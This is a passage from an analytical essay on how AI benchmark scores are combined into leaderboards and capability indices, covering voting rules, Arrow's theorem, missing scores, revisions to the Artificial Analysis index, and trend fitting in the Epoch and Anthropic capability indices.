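Fixed endpoints leave the spreads unequal too. If every model scored between 7 and 8.5 on WildBench, the rescaled scores would run only from 0.67 to 0.83, and the test would do little to separate the models. In Xu and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean of 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.674. They attribute its lead mainly to a high score on Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad-style mathematics. Other models came first on the other four tests. A lead of 0.005 in the mean of five tests is 0.025 in total, so a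 score 2.5 points lower on Omni-MATH would have erased it.

Unequal influence can be reasonable. If models really differ more in mathematics than in dialogue, an average in percentage points reflects that. Standardizing treats one standard deviation as equally important on every test, even a saturated one. The analyst has to judge how much a gain on one test is worth compared with a gain on another, even when choosing equal weights.

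### Voting rules as an alternative

Researchers have borrowed voting rules to avoid comparing points across tests. Each test ranks the models, as a voter would rank candidates, and the rule combines the rankings. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) proposed the Kemeny consensus, which is the ranking with the fewest pairwise differences from the individual tests' rankings. Finding it can take impractically long, so the paper used the Borda count as an approximation.

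In simulations, multiplying one test's scores by a large enough number made the ranking by arithmetic mean follow that test, while the Borda ranking did not change. On real leaderboards, the two rankings mostly agreed. Kendall's tau between them was 0.92 for 105 systems on GLUE, 0.91 for 24 on SuperGLUE and 0.82 for 15 on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. The same system came first in both rankings on each benchmark, although the system in third place on XTREME by the mean came sixth by Borda.

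*VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight rules for ranking models, including plurality, which counts only first places, and Copeland's rule. Under Copeland's rule, one model beats another if it does better on more tests, and a model's score is the number of models it beats minus the number that beat it. On SuperGLUE, plurality and Copeland's rule both gave a different winner from the arithmetic mean. On GLUE, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places under some rules.

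Compared with Colombo and colleagues, Rofin and colleagues report a much lower tau between the mean and the Borda count, only 0.24 for 22 systems on SuperGLUE. They also report that the two rankings had the same top five and the same bottom seven. That overlap guarantees a tau of at least 0.34, so the reported tau and overlap cannot both be right. The estimate of about 0.9 is more believable, which suggests that switching from the mean to Borda usually moves models only a few places.

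Voting rules have the weakness that adding a system can change the order of those already ranked. Rofin and colleagues began with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often an addition changed the existing order. On GLUE, with 30 systems, this happened 8.0 times on average with the Borda count and 2.8 times with Copeland's rule. It never happened with the arithmetic or geometric mean.

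Earlier leaderboards in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a framework in maintenance mode since June 2026, ranked models by mean win rate, partly because their tests used different metrics. Xu and colleagues switched to the mean score because a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison and can change with tiny differences in score. If ten models score 80.0, 80.1 and so on up to 80.9, one extra point moves the last model to first place and raises its win rate on that test from 0% to 100%. On another test, a 20-point lead over the next model counts no more than a 0.1-point lead.

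### Arrow's theorem and irrelevant models

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with three models and nine tests. From best to worst, the order is 1, 2, 3 on four tests, 2, 3, 1 on three tests and 3, 1, 2 on two. Across all nine tests, models 1 and 2 have ten pairwise wins each and model 3 has seven, so models 1 and 2 tie for first.

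Adding a fourth model leaves the relative order of the first three unchanged on every test. The new model loses to model 2 on all nine tests but beats model 1 on three. Model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16, so model 2 leads alone. Zhang and Hardt print 17 for model 1, which does not affect the order.

Comparing only two models at a time removes this dependence on the added model but can leave no overall winner. Among the original three, model 1 beats model 2 on six tests to three, model 2 beats model 3 on seven to two, and model 3 beats model 1 on five to four. The majorities form a cycle, in which each model loses to one of the others.

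The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that such trouble is unavoidable for rules that use only rankings. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks, with at least three models and three tests, no such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

1. No single test always determines the final order.
2. If every test places A above B, the final ranking does too.
3. The final order of A and B depends only on how the tests order A and B, so other models are irrelevant.
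4. The rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of test results.

Mean win rate fails the third condition, and majority comparison fails the fourth because it can produce cycles. The theorem does not cover the arithmetic mean, because the mean uses the size of score differences. The mean's ranking of two models does not depend on the other models, but this requires assuming that points are comparable across tests.

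*Beyond Arrow* (2026) argues that the fourth condition is too strict for benchmarks, because real tests do not produce every conceivable combination of rankings. A consistent rule becomes possible if the combinations are suitably restricted. One restriction requires that the models fit on a line, for example from small and fast to large and accurate. Each test must favour some point on that line and rank models lower the further they are from it in either direction. Majority comparisons then cannot form a cycle. This is a good answer to the theorem in principle, but anyone building an aggregate has to check that the restriction holds for the actual tests, and a new test or model could violate it.

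### Diversity and sensitivity

Arrow's theorem shows that reversals are possible but not how common they are, so Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of existing benchmarks. Diversity is how much the tests disagree about the order of the models, from 0 when all give the same ranking to 1 when the rankings are unrelated. Sensitivity is how far the final ranking can move after a change that should not matter.

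For benchmarks that average scores, the experiment replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This keeps the expected order of the models on that test but shrinks the gaps between them. If a share α of the answers stays intact, the gaps shrink to α times their original size, which affects the ranking just as multiplying the test's weight by α would. The experiment therefore measures how much the ranking depends on the weights.

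An algorithm searched for the pattern of noise that changed each ranking most:

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move by one model, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, top 100 models | 0.82 | 54% | 0.86 |
| GLUE, 87 models | 0.16 | 11% | 0.72 |
| SuperGLUE, 28 models | 0.13 | 12% | 0.33 |

Across the benchmarks that average scores, diversity and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.96. Part of this relationship is mathematically necessary, because positive weights can't change the order when all the tests agree on it, but the size of the effect in real benchmarks is still informative.

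These results describe a worst case. The search could leave 1% or less of a test's answers intact, so one test could count at least 100 times as much as another. A milder version kept at least half of every test's answers, so no weight was more than twice any other. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, this version still reversed 13% of pairs and moved one model by about 45 places. This result is more relevant to ordinary practice, because many analysts would accept weights that differ by a factor of two.

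For benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of models, then added weaker ones to change their order as much as possible. In more than half of these benchmarks, at least one model moved half the maximum distance or more. But the number of models was sometimes very small. One image-generation benchmark had 26 models, so the top fifth was about five, and the largest move was two places. Diversity and sensitivity were also less closely linked in these benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.61 for reversed pairs.

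Copying one test many times would make a benchmark's ranking insensitive to the weights, so low sensitivity is not a sufficient goal. Benchmark builders want diverse tests because models have different strengths, but when those tests rank models very differently, a single overall ranking depends heavily on the weights. In that case, reporting separate scores is more informative than searching for the most stable average.

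### How many tests it takes to top the table

Aggregation rules also differ in how easily a developer can exploit them. A developer who trains a model on the test questions can raise its score without improving the ability being tested. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on for a given model to come first. It assumes that the model would then score 100% on those tasks and that its other scores would not change.

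Under the arithmetic mean, the developer starts with the tasks where the model has the most to gain. Suppose a model averages 60% on 24 tasks and the leader averages 75%. The model needs 24 × 15 = 360 more points to match the leader. If it scores 60% on every task, gaining the remaining 40 points on nine of them is enough.

Under the mean win rate, a perfect score counts for no more than a narrow first place, so a few large gains help a model less. Gordienko and colleagues also tested the median score and pairwise majority, under which the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks. They used results for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and for 4,507 models on 24 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH).

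| Rule | Tasks needed by the median model, MMLU | Tasks needed by the median model, BBH | Models that could top BBH with five tasks or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 of 57 | 13 of 24 | 0.98% |
| Median score | 23 of 57 | 12 of 24 | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 of 57 | 12 of 24 | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 of 57 | 22 of 24 | 0.49% |

Mean win rate is clearly the hardest rule for a typical model to exploit. Under pairwise majority, first place on half the tasks is always enough, so no model could need more than 29 subjects or 12 tasks.

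But a developer is more likely to cheat with a model that is already near the top, as Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge. The last column reflects that risk better. In it, pairwise majority looks slightly safer than mean win rate, although the confidence intervals overlap. The arithmetic mean still does worse than either and puts about twice as many models within reach of first place as mean win rate does.

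Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the optimal set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because ordinary optimization software solved the problem for every model in both datasets.

The calculation covers one way a developer can manipulate the aggregate, but whoever builds the aggregate can manipulate it in other ways. Mean win rate is less affected by training on a few tests, but the builder can change the order of the leaders by adding or removing other models. The arithmetic mean prevents that reordering but is more affected by training on a few tests. The better rule therefore depends on whether the main risk comes from the developers or the builder. Publishing the rule and the list of models in advance removes much of the risk from the builder.

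### Sum scores and factor scores

Psychologists have a similar dispute about whether to add up the items of a scale or weight them by a factor model. In *Thinking Twice About Sum Scores*, McNeish and Wolf (2020) argued that a plain sum carries the assumptions of a factor model in which every item has the same loading and the same error variance, and that researchers rarely check whether this model fits their data. Two people with the same total may have answered very differently, and a model that allows unequal loadings can give them different scores.

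Widaman and Revelle (2023) replied in *Thinking Thrice About Sum Scores, and Then Some More About Measurement and Analysis* that researchers can use a sum without accepting that restrictive model. A sum is simply a total, and classical test theory provides ways to assess its reliability. When the items measure one thing, sum scores and factor scores usually correlate very highly. Sums are also easier to compare between studies, because estimated weights change from sample to sample. McNeish (2023) answered that the two kinds of score can have different psychometric properties even when they correlate at 0.98.

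A worked example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose five standardized items reflect one factor, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The best weight for an item with loading λ is proportional to λ / (1 − λ²), the loading divided by the item's unique variance. The strongest item gets a weight of 2.22 and the weakest 0.48, a ratio of almost five to one. Yet the results are close:

| Property | Plain sum | Factor score |
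|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true factor | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Reliability | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Measured effect if the treatment raises the factor by 0.5 standard deviations | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The two scores correlate at 0.97. For a trial that compares group means, using the best weights increases power about as much as recruiting 7% more participants. The choice of weights matters more for decisions about individuals. If the scores are normally distributed and a clinic divides people at the average, 8% of people will be above the average on one score and below it on the other.

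This calculation favours the factor score because it uses the true loadings. In practice researchers must estimate the loadings, and the estimates depend on how they extract the factors and how many they keep. A plain sum avoids those choices, which is a strong reason to prefer it as the main outcome of a trial with a well-tested scale. The case for a sum is weaker if some items have very low loadings, or if the questionnaire covers several factors and the total hides which one changed.

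Factor weights suit a scale better than an index, because they give little weight to any item that correlates weakly with the rest, even an essential one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory, also gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal, according to Epoch AI. Such weighting makes sense for measuring one general capability, but a safety score also has to reflect a dangerous failure on a test that has little in common with the others.

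As with item selection, researchers can estimate factor weights in an earlier sample and fix them before the new data arrive. Other teams can then apply the same formula to their own data.

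## Missing scores and revised versions of an index

A formula fixed in advance still requires a score for every model on every benchmark, and public tables of AI results are mostly empty. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which filled only 10.3% of the table. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, yet its table of 605 configurations and 14 benchmarks was only 64% full.

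### Why scores are missing

Some gaps have little to do with how good a model is. The benchmark may be newer than the model, or the developer may have withdrawn the model. Testing is also expensive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that running one model through the Artificial Analysis index cost $9,940. Analysts can adjust for gaps that depend only on things they can observe, such as release date.

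Gaps in developers' own reports are harder to handle, because developers usually choose what to publish after seeing the results. A developer who leaves out a weak score creates a gap that depends on the missing number itself, and the rest of the table may not reveal it. Lin and Lin could not identify why scores were missing from their data. A missing score might mean a poor result, a test that nobody ran, or a test that the developer thought too easy to mention. To test how much harm selective gaps could do, they deleted scores from a nearly complete table of BIG-bench results. The more strongly the deletions depended on the scores, the worse the rankings became compared with random deletions.

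### Four ways to treat a gap

Suppose three models take four tests, and the developer of model A does not publish its score of 20 on the last one.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average of all four | Average of published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 20 (unpublished) | 57.5 | 70.0 |
| B | 78 | 70 | 62 | 40 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 42.5 | 42.5 |

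Averaging what is present puts A 7.5 points ahead of B, although A is really 5 points behind. Under this rule, a developer gains by leaving out any result below the model's own average. The other common treatments give different answers:

- **Complete cases.** The analyst keeps only the tests that every model has taken, and A and B tie at 70. But A's developer has now removed test 4 from everyone's score. The alternative is to drop A, which can leave few models, as it did in Zhu's study.
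- **Imputation.** The analyst fills the gap with an estimate. B and C average 30 on test 4, and using that for A gives it 60.0, so B leads by 2.5. The order is right only by luck. Filling gaps with averages pulls every model towards the middle, so it penalizes strong models for a gap and rewards weak ones.
- **A model of ability and difficulty.** On the first three tests, A scores 10 points above the average of B and C. If it kept that advantage, it would score 40 on test 4 and average 62.5, level with B. Item response theory, which the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, applies the same idea with curves that flatten near 0% and 100%.

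The last treatment removes the reward for skipping a test that is hard for everyone. It can't detect a test on which A did unusually badly, because it predicts the missing score from the results A's developer chose to publish. A useful check is to calculate the missing score needed for the ranking to hold. Here A beats B only if it scored more than 40 on test 4, so a cautious reader would want to see that score.

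Lin and Lin compared several ways of handling missing scores by withholding groups of related benchmarks, ranking the models on the rest, and correlating that ranking with the models' order on each withheld benchmark. Across 120 withheld benchmarks, filling gaps with averages before a principal component analysis gave a mean correlation of 0.652. A plain average of the available standardized scores gave 0.765. A one-factor model fitted only to the observed scores reached 0.779, or 0.815 with a separate baseline for each benchmark. The ability-and-difficulty models reached about 0.80.

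In a second comparison that required more scores per model, the plain average came closer to the best method, at 0.827 against 0.849. The treatment of missing scores may therefore matter less when fewer are missing, although the two comparisons also used different models and benchmarks. Neither comparison shows which method works best when developers hide weak results, because developers had published every score that was withheld for testing.

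### Keeping more benchmarks without counting duplicates twice

Curating an index discards most of the available scores, while using a larger pool can mean counting near-duplicates several times. Lin and Lin tested the two effects separately.

To test whether the extra evidence helped, they ranked the same models using ten benchmarks from an older version of the Artificial Analysis index and again using the full pool. The full pool raised the ranking's correlation with withheld benchmarks by 0.035 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.052) when every model had at least three scores from the curated set, and by 0.036 under a looser requirement. The gain was almost the same when all benchmarks had equal weights, so it came from the extra evidence rather than the weighting.

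Part of the gain may reflect differences in how developers ran the tests. After Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks with unresolved differences in settings, the gain fell to 0.024 and was not significant once they corrected for multiple comparisons. They found a clearer benefit on the BIG-bench table, where testing conditions were uniform. Going from ten tasks to the full pool raised the correlation there from 0.17 to 0.25, which is still low.

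For near-duplicates, they converted each benchmark's written description into a vector and gave benchmark i a weight of

w_i ∝ 1 / Σ_j k(d_ij)

Here d_ij is the distance between two descriptions, and k is 1 for identical descriptions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The sum includes the benchmark itself, so an isolated benchmark has a weight of 1. If someone lists a benchmark five times, each listing gets a weight of 1/5, and the five together count as one benchmark.

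Lin and Lin then took each of eight benchmarks in turn, added four exact copies of it, and measured how far the 354 models moved in the ranking. The average move was 5.9 places for a plain average of standardized scores, 1.9 for the ability-and-difficulty model with equal weights, and 0.6 with the new weights. Some models still moved much further, by up to 44 places.

The advantage disappeared when only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies. The average move was then 0.76 places with the new weights and 0.68 with equal weights. The benchmark has a total weight of 1, as intended, for a model with all five scores, but only 1/5 for a model with just the original, so a result that the developer reported has almost no effect.

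The remedy is to compute the weights separately for each model, summing only over the benchmarks it reports. The original benchmark then gets full weight for a model with no scores on the copies. This cut the average move to 0.15 places. The problem is common in real data because developers often report only one of two similar benchmarks. For the typical benchmark, only 36% of models with a score on it also had one on its nearest neighbour.

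One reason for caution about this method is that Lin and Lin devised the per-model rule after seeing the original one fail, and tested it mostly on exact copies. Neither set of weights clearly improved predictions of withheld benchmarks, so the benefit is stability. Benchmarks with similar descriptions also may not be duplicates, since Diddee and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same use can rank models in opposite orders. No weighting rule can restore a score that a developer has left out.

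### The Artificial Analysis index in 2026

Even when no scores are missing, scores from different dates may not be comparable, because publishers change what goes into an index. Artificial Analysis lists nine numbered versions of its Intelligence Index for 2026, from v4.0 in January to v5.0.1 in November. The table shows the main changes.

| Version | Entered | Left | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
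| v4.0, January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench, MMLU-Pro | Top score fell from 73 to 50 |
| v4.1, 16 June | Newer versions of three agent tests | IFBench and the three older versions | Claude Fable 5 fell from 64.9 to 60 |
| v4.1.1, 6 August | New graders for three tests, updated τ³-Banking | Old graders | Most models moved by less than a point |
| v4.2, 4 September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points |
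| v4.3, 7 September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | That lead grew to 6 points |
| v5.0, October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | Lead over the best open model grew from 3 to 12 points |

By October, all ten tests in the January version had been changed or removed. Harder tests caused the 23-point fall in the top score in January, which The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported. The June revision changed models' scores by different amounts, so readers can't convert earlier scores to later ones by subtracting a fixed number. The earlier scores below come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*, which republished them on 7 June, and the later ones come from the change note by Artificial Analysis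 (2026).

| Model | Before v4.1 | v4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |

In the new version, DeepSeek V4 Pro moved ahead of MiMo-V2.5-Pro and into a tie with MiniMax M3. A straight line fitted to these six pairs of old and new scores has a slope of 1.45, so the gaps between models are generally larger in the new version. New scores predicted from this line are still off by 3.4 points for DeepSeek and 2.9 for Gemini. Some of these errors may come from different reasoning settings, which are not included in the republished list.

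The August revision changed no weights and added no benchmarks. Artificial Analysis reported that the largest rise was 2.7 points, and put Claude Opus 5 at 63. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* had put it at 61, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5. If nothing else changed in between, better grading raised Opus 5's score by more than its one-point lead over Fable 5.

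The two September versions came three days apart, which makes the effect of replacing tests easier to trace. Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol under v4.2. For v4.3, it replaced tests worth 15% of the index and kept the other weights the same, and Astra scored 53 to Sol's 47. Astra led by 19.2 percentage points on the new Terminal-Bench, which adds 1.9 points to its lead at a weight of 10%. Sol scored 89% on the old one, so Astra could have gained at most 1.1 points from it. Replacing this nearly saturated test therefore accounts for at least 0.8 points of the increase in Astra's lead.

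The October result is harder to interpret. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, attributes the growing gap between open and closed models to private questions, which developers can't train on. Private questions or answers did rise to 60% of the index's weight. But v5.0 also changed the tasks and the grading, and open models may be worse at the new tasks. Comparing the same models on public and private questions of equal difficulty would help separate the two explanations. The size of the gap also depends on what counts as open. The 12-point gap is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the model weights. The best model with released weights scored 32, which is 26 points behind the leader.

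### Comparing scores across versions

Claude Opus 4.8's 61.4 from early June and GPT-6 Astra's 53 from September come from different versions of the index, so the higher score does not show that the older model is better. GPT-5.6 Sol was scored under both v4.1 and v4.3, which allows a fairer comparison. Sol beat Opus 4.8 by 59 to 56 under v4.1, and Astra beat Sol by 53 to 47 under v4.3. This suggests that Astra is ahead of Opus 4.8, provided that Sol would still beat Opus 4.8 on the newer tests. Scoring all three models under one version would settle the question.

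That requires the publisher to run older models on the new tests. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of model designs, found Artificial Analysis pages for 87 of the models in it, but only 15 had v5.0 totals on 2 November. He stores the scores from each version separately. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, stopped using the index because v5 had re-scored only the newest models. The revision therefore created new missing scores, mostly among older models. To compare models released years apart, Artificial Analysis now offers a separate Progress Index, which uses item response theory to put them on one scale.

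A single scale can also change between editions. According to Globaia, Epoch refits its whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so earlier scores can shift by a few points. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the gap between their estimated abilities sets the size of a point. If a first fit gives these two models abilities of 1.0 and 3.0, and a newer model 4.1, each unit of ability equals 10 points and the newer model scores 161. If new results then raise the estimate for GPT-5 to 3.2, each unit equals only 9.1 points and the newer model drops to 158, even though its own estimated ability is unchanged.

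Scores for models with few results are likely to shift more between editions. In a dataset compiled by Vyas, models had results on 4 to 21 of the index's 37 benchmarks, with a median of 8. If a model has four results, a new one becomes a fifth of the evidence for its score. In July, Epoch put Fable 5 at 161 and Opus 5 at 159, a difference no larger than the usual shift between editions. A refit may move both scores in the same direction, so it is safer to compare scores from the same edition.

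Epoch AI mixed editions of an index in an analysis of whether progress has accelerated. It added a GPT-3.5 score from an earlier study to current index values, which extended the data back to March 2022. If GPT-3.5's scores in the two editions differ by a few points, the error affects the earliest point, where it has the most influence on a trend line. Refitting GPT-3.5 along with the other models would avoid this.

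### Announced and unannounced changes

Keeping an index unchanged misleads readers once its tests are saturated or their answers have leaked. An update is legitimate if the publisher has a reason that applies to every model, announces the change and gives the new index its own version number. If the publisher doesn't announce the change, readers may think a model is better or worse when only the calculation has changed, even if the new calculation is more accurate.

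Artificial Analysis mostly meets this standard, publishing dated notes and full weights for its larger revisions. Earlier in the year, however, it twice replaced grader models and re-anchored one test's scale under v4.0, and its history lists these changes without dates or separate version numbers. Two scores labelled v4.0 may therefore come from slightly different calculations. It did give the August change of graders its own version number.

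An analyst who announces a change to an index still chooses when to make it. Artificial Analysis said in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, then brought forward parts of v5 because the frontier was moving so fast. It had planned those parts for months, which makes it less likely that it chose them to suit a particular model. But it could already see the leading models' scores when it decided which parts to release first. Outsiders cannot run the private questions, so Artificial Analysis itself would have to score every current model under both versions to show which ones gained from a revision.

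## Turning capability scores into trends and time horizons

To show that AI progress is speeding up, an analyst needs comparable scores for models released over several years. Single benchmarks rarely provide them, because a test hard enough for the newest models gives older ones a score near zero. Analysts usually combine many benchmarks into one scale, plot the best models by release date and measure the slope. They must choose how to build the scale, which models to plot, where to start the series and whether to fit one line or two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead measures ability by the length of task a model can complete, but its results also depend on modelling choices.

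### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles item response theory, except that it uses each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

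The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and model B scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. The log-odds of 88% is about 2, which divided by the slope puts B's ability 1 unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty. B's 50% puts its ability level with the hard benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark is 1 unit harder. Model A took only the easy benchmark and scored 73%, which puts it half a unit above that benchmark. Model C took only the hard benchmark and scored 27%, which puts it half a unit below that one and therefore half a unit above the easy one. The method rates A and C as equal.

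Now suppose B's developer had trained it heavily on the skills in the hard benchmark, and B scored 73% there. The hard benchmark would seem only half a unit harder than the easy one, and C would drop half a unit behind A, although A's and C's scores had not changed. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, half a unit is about 11 months.

This happens because the formula gives each model a single ability. Ho and colleagues chose this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that it is false. The formula still predicts scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, but some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Whether benchmark data reflect one factor or several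 therefore matters for trends too. If most new benchmarks test coding, for example, the index will increasingly track progress in coding.

*Messier* (2026) pools results from tests of AI agents and fits a simpler model, with one ability per AI model and one difficulty per task, to results on individual tasks. Across 74 AI models, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the Epoch index. This supports the index's ranking, but claims about pace also depend on the distances between models' scores, which a rank correlation does not measure.

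Those distances depend partly on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which did about as well as the S-shaped curve in cross-validation. As with log-odds and percentage points, the same scores can imply steady progress under the S-shaped curve but slowing progress under the straight line. Overlapping benchmarks should reduce this problem, because most models then have some scores in the middle range, where the two curves are similar.

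Researchers also choose which score to use when a model has several. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, the Epoch index takes the highest score across settings such as the level of reasoning effort. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and newer models often come with more settings than older ones, so this rule may make the trend slightly steeper.

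### Measuring the pace of progress

Ho and colleagues fitted a line through the models that set a new record when they were released. Ability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. To make the units easier to interpret, they compared abilities with METR's time horizons and derived a conversion:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 C_m − 4.58)

A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, which means that it doubles about every four months.

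The slope doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median slope was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64. The start date mattered more. The main analysis began in 2023 because earlier data are sparse. With the earlier data included, the slope fell to 0.42, below the main interval, and the doubling time rose to 5.4 months. Neither figure is wrong if progress has sped up, because a single line through both periods averages a slower pace with a faster one. But the interval around a slope doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing the period.

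To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted two connected lines and estimated from the data where they met. The estimated break was in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of the twofold increase they had set as the threshold for detection. Including the earlier data reduced the increase to about 1.7-fold.

A method that can place the break anywhere will sometimes find one by chance. When Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data with no acceleration, the method detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If real accelerations occurred in one period out of five and the method detected every one, only about 40% of its detections would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it only to flag periods for further investigation.

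The 2024 break has some outside support. On METR's tasks, the doubling time appeared to fall from about seven months to four at around the same time, a 1.75-fold speed-up. The two measures use different tests but many of the same models.

### Anthropic's slope ratios

In April 2026, Anthropic applied a similar method to its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an internal version of the Epoch index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks link the two sets of data, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

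The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit the ability-and-difficulty model, treating each setting of a model as a separate model.
2. Keep the highest-scoring setting of each Claude model, and only the models that set a new record.
3. Choose an earlier model as the breakpoint, and fit one line up to it and another after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

Anthropic repeated the last two steps with each of the three previous models as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary of the card, lists the ratio as 4.28 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6, 1.86 at Claude Opus 4.5 and about 2.0 at Claude Sonnet 4.5. Moving the break from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.5 barely changes the slope before it, from 15.7 to 15.5 points a year, but lowers the slope after it from 67.4 to 28.8.

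A simplified example shows why. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and each scores 5 points more than the last, ending at 110, 115 and 120. Two months later, a new model scores 128. The earlier slope is 15 points a year. If the later slope is the straight line from the breakpoint to the new model, the results are:

| Breakpoint | Later slope, points a year | Ratio | Ratio if the new model scores 125.5 |
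|---|---|---|---|
| Model at 120 | 48 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Model at 115 | 26 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Model at 110 | 21.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The closer the breakpoint is to the end, the more the ratio depends on the newest score. The ratio also depends on the date assigned to the newest model. If the developer dated that model a month earlier, perhaps because staff were already using it, the highest ratio would double to 6.4. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the card appeared, so choosing between internal and public dates could matter in practice.

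The range is awkward because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an important threshold if AI is the cause, and the slope ratio can be below 2 or far above it depending on the breakpoint. By reporting the whole range, Anthropic kept readers from mistaking the ratio at one breakpoint for the result. Anthropic also calls the ratio relatively stable in tests that removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, but acknowledges in the card's conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. The evidence for an upward bend is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

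### Which benchmarks enter the trend

Anthropic says benchmark selection is its greatest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable set could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the capability tests it already tracked, which avoids picking tests to suit this result. But a company tends to track the skills it is trying to improve. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so relatively few could measure its score precisely.

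The card's error bars come from refitting the model 100 times, each time to a random 80% of the benchmarks. Refitting shows whether the result depends on a few benchmarks, but it cannot correct for a bias in the whole collection. If 70% of the benchmarks test coding, about 70% of each random sample will too. Fitting the model separately to coding, mathematics and other subjects would better test whether the bend is general.

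The commentary *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Anthropic may also optimize its models for its internal benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for a similar effect in public data by comparing benchmarks with and without scores reported by leading developers. Models were 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks with reported scores, equal to about 11 weeks of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size. The comparison did not include Anthropic's internal tests, so it offers only weak reassurance about Anthropic's index.

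Outsiders can check little of this because they can apply the method to public scores but cannot run the private benchmarks. The card shows the AECI scores only in a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* relies on values read off the image.

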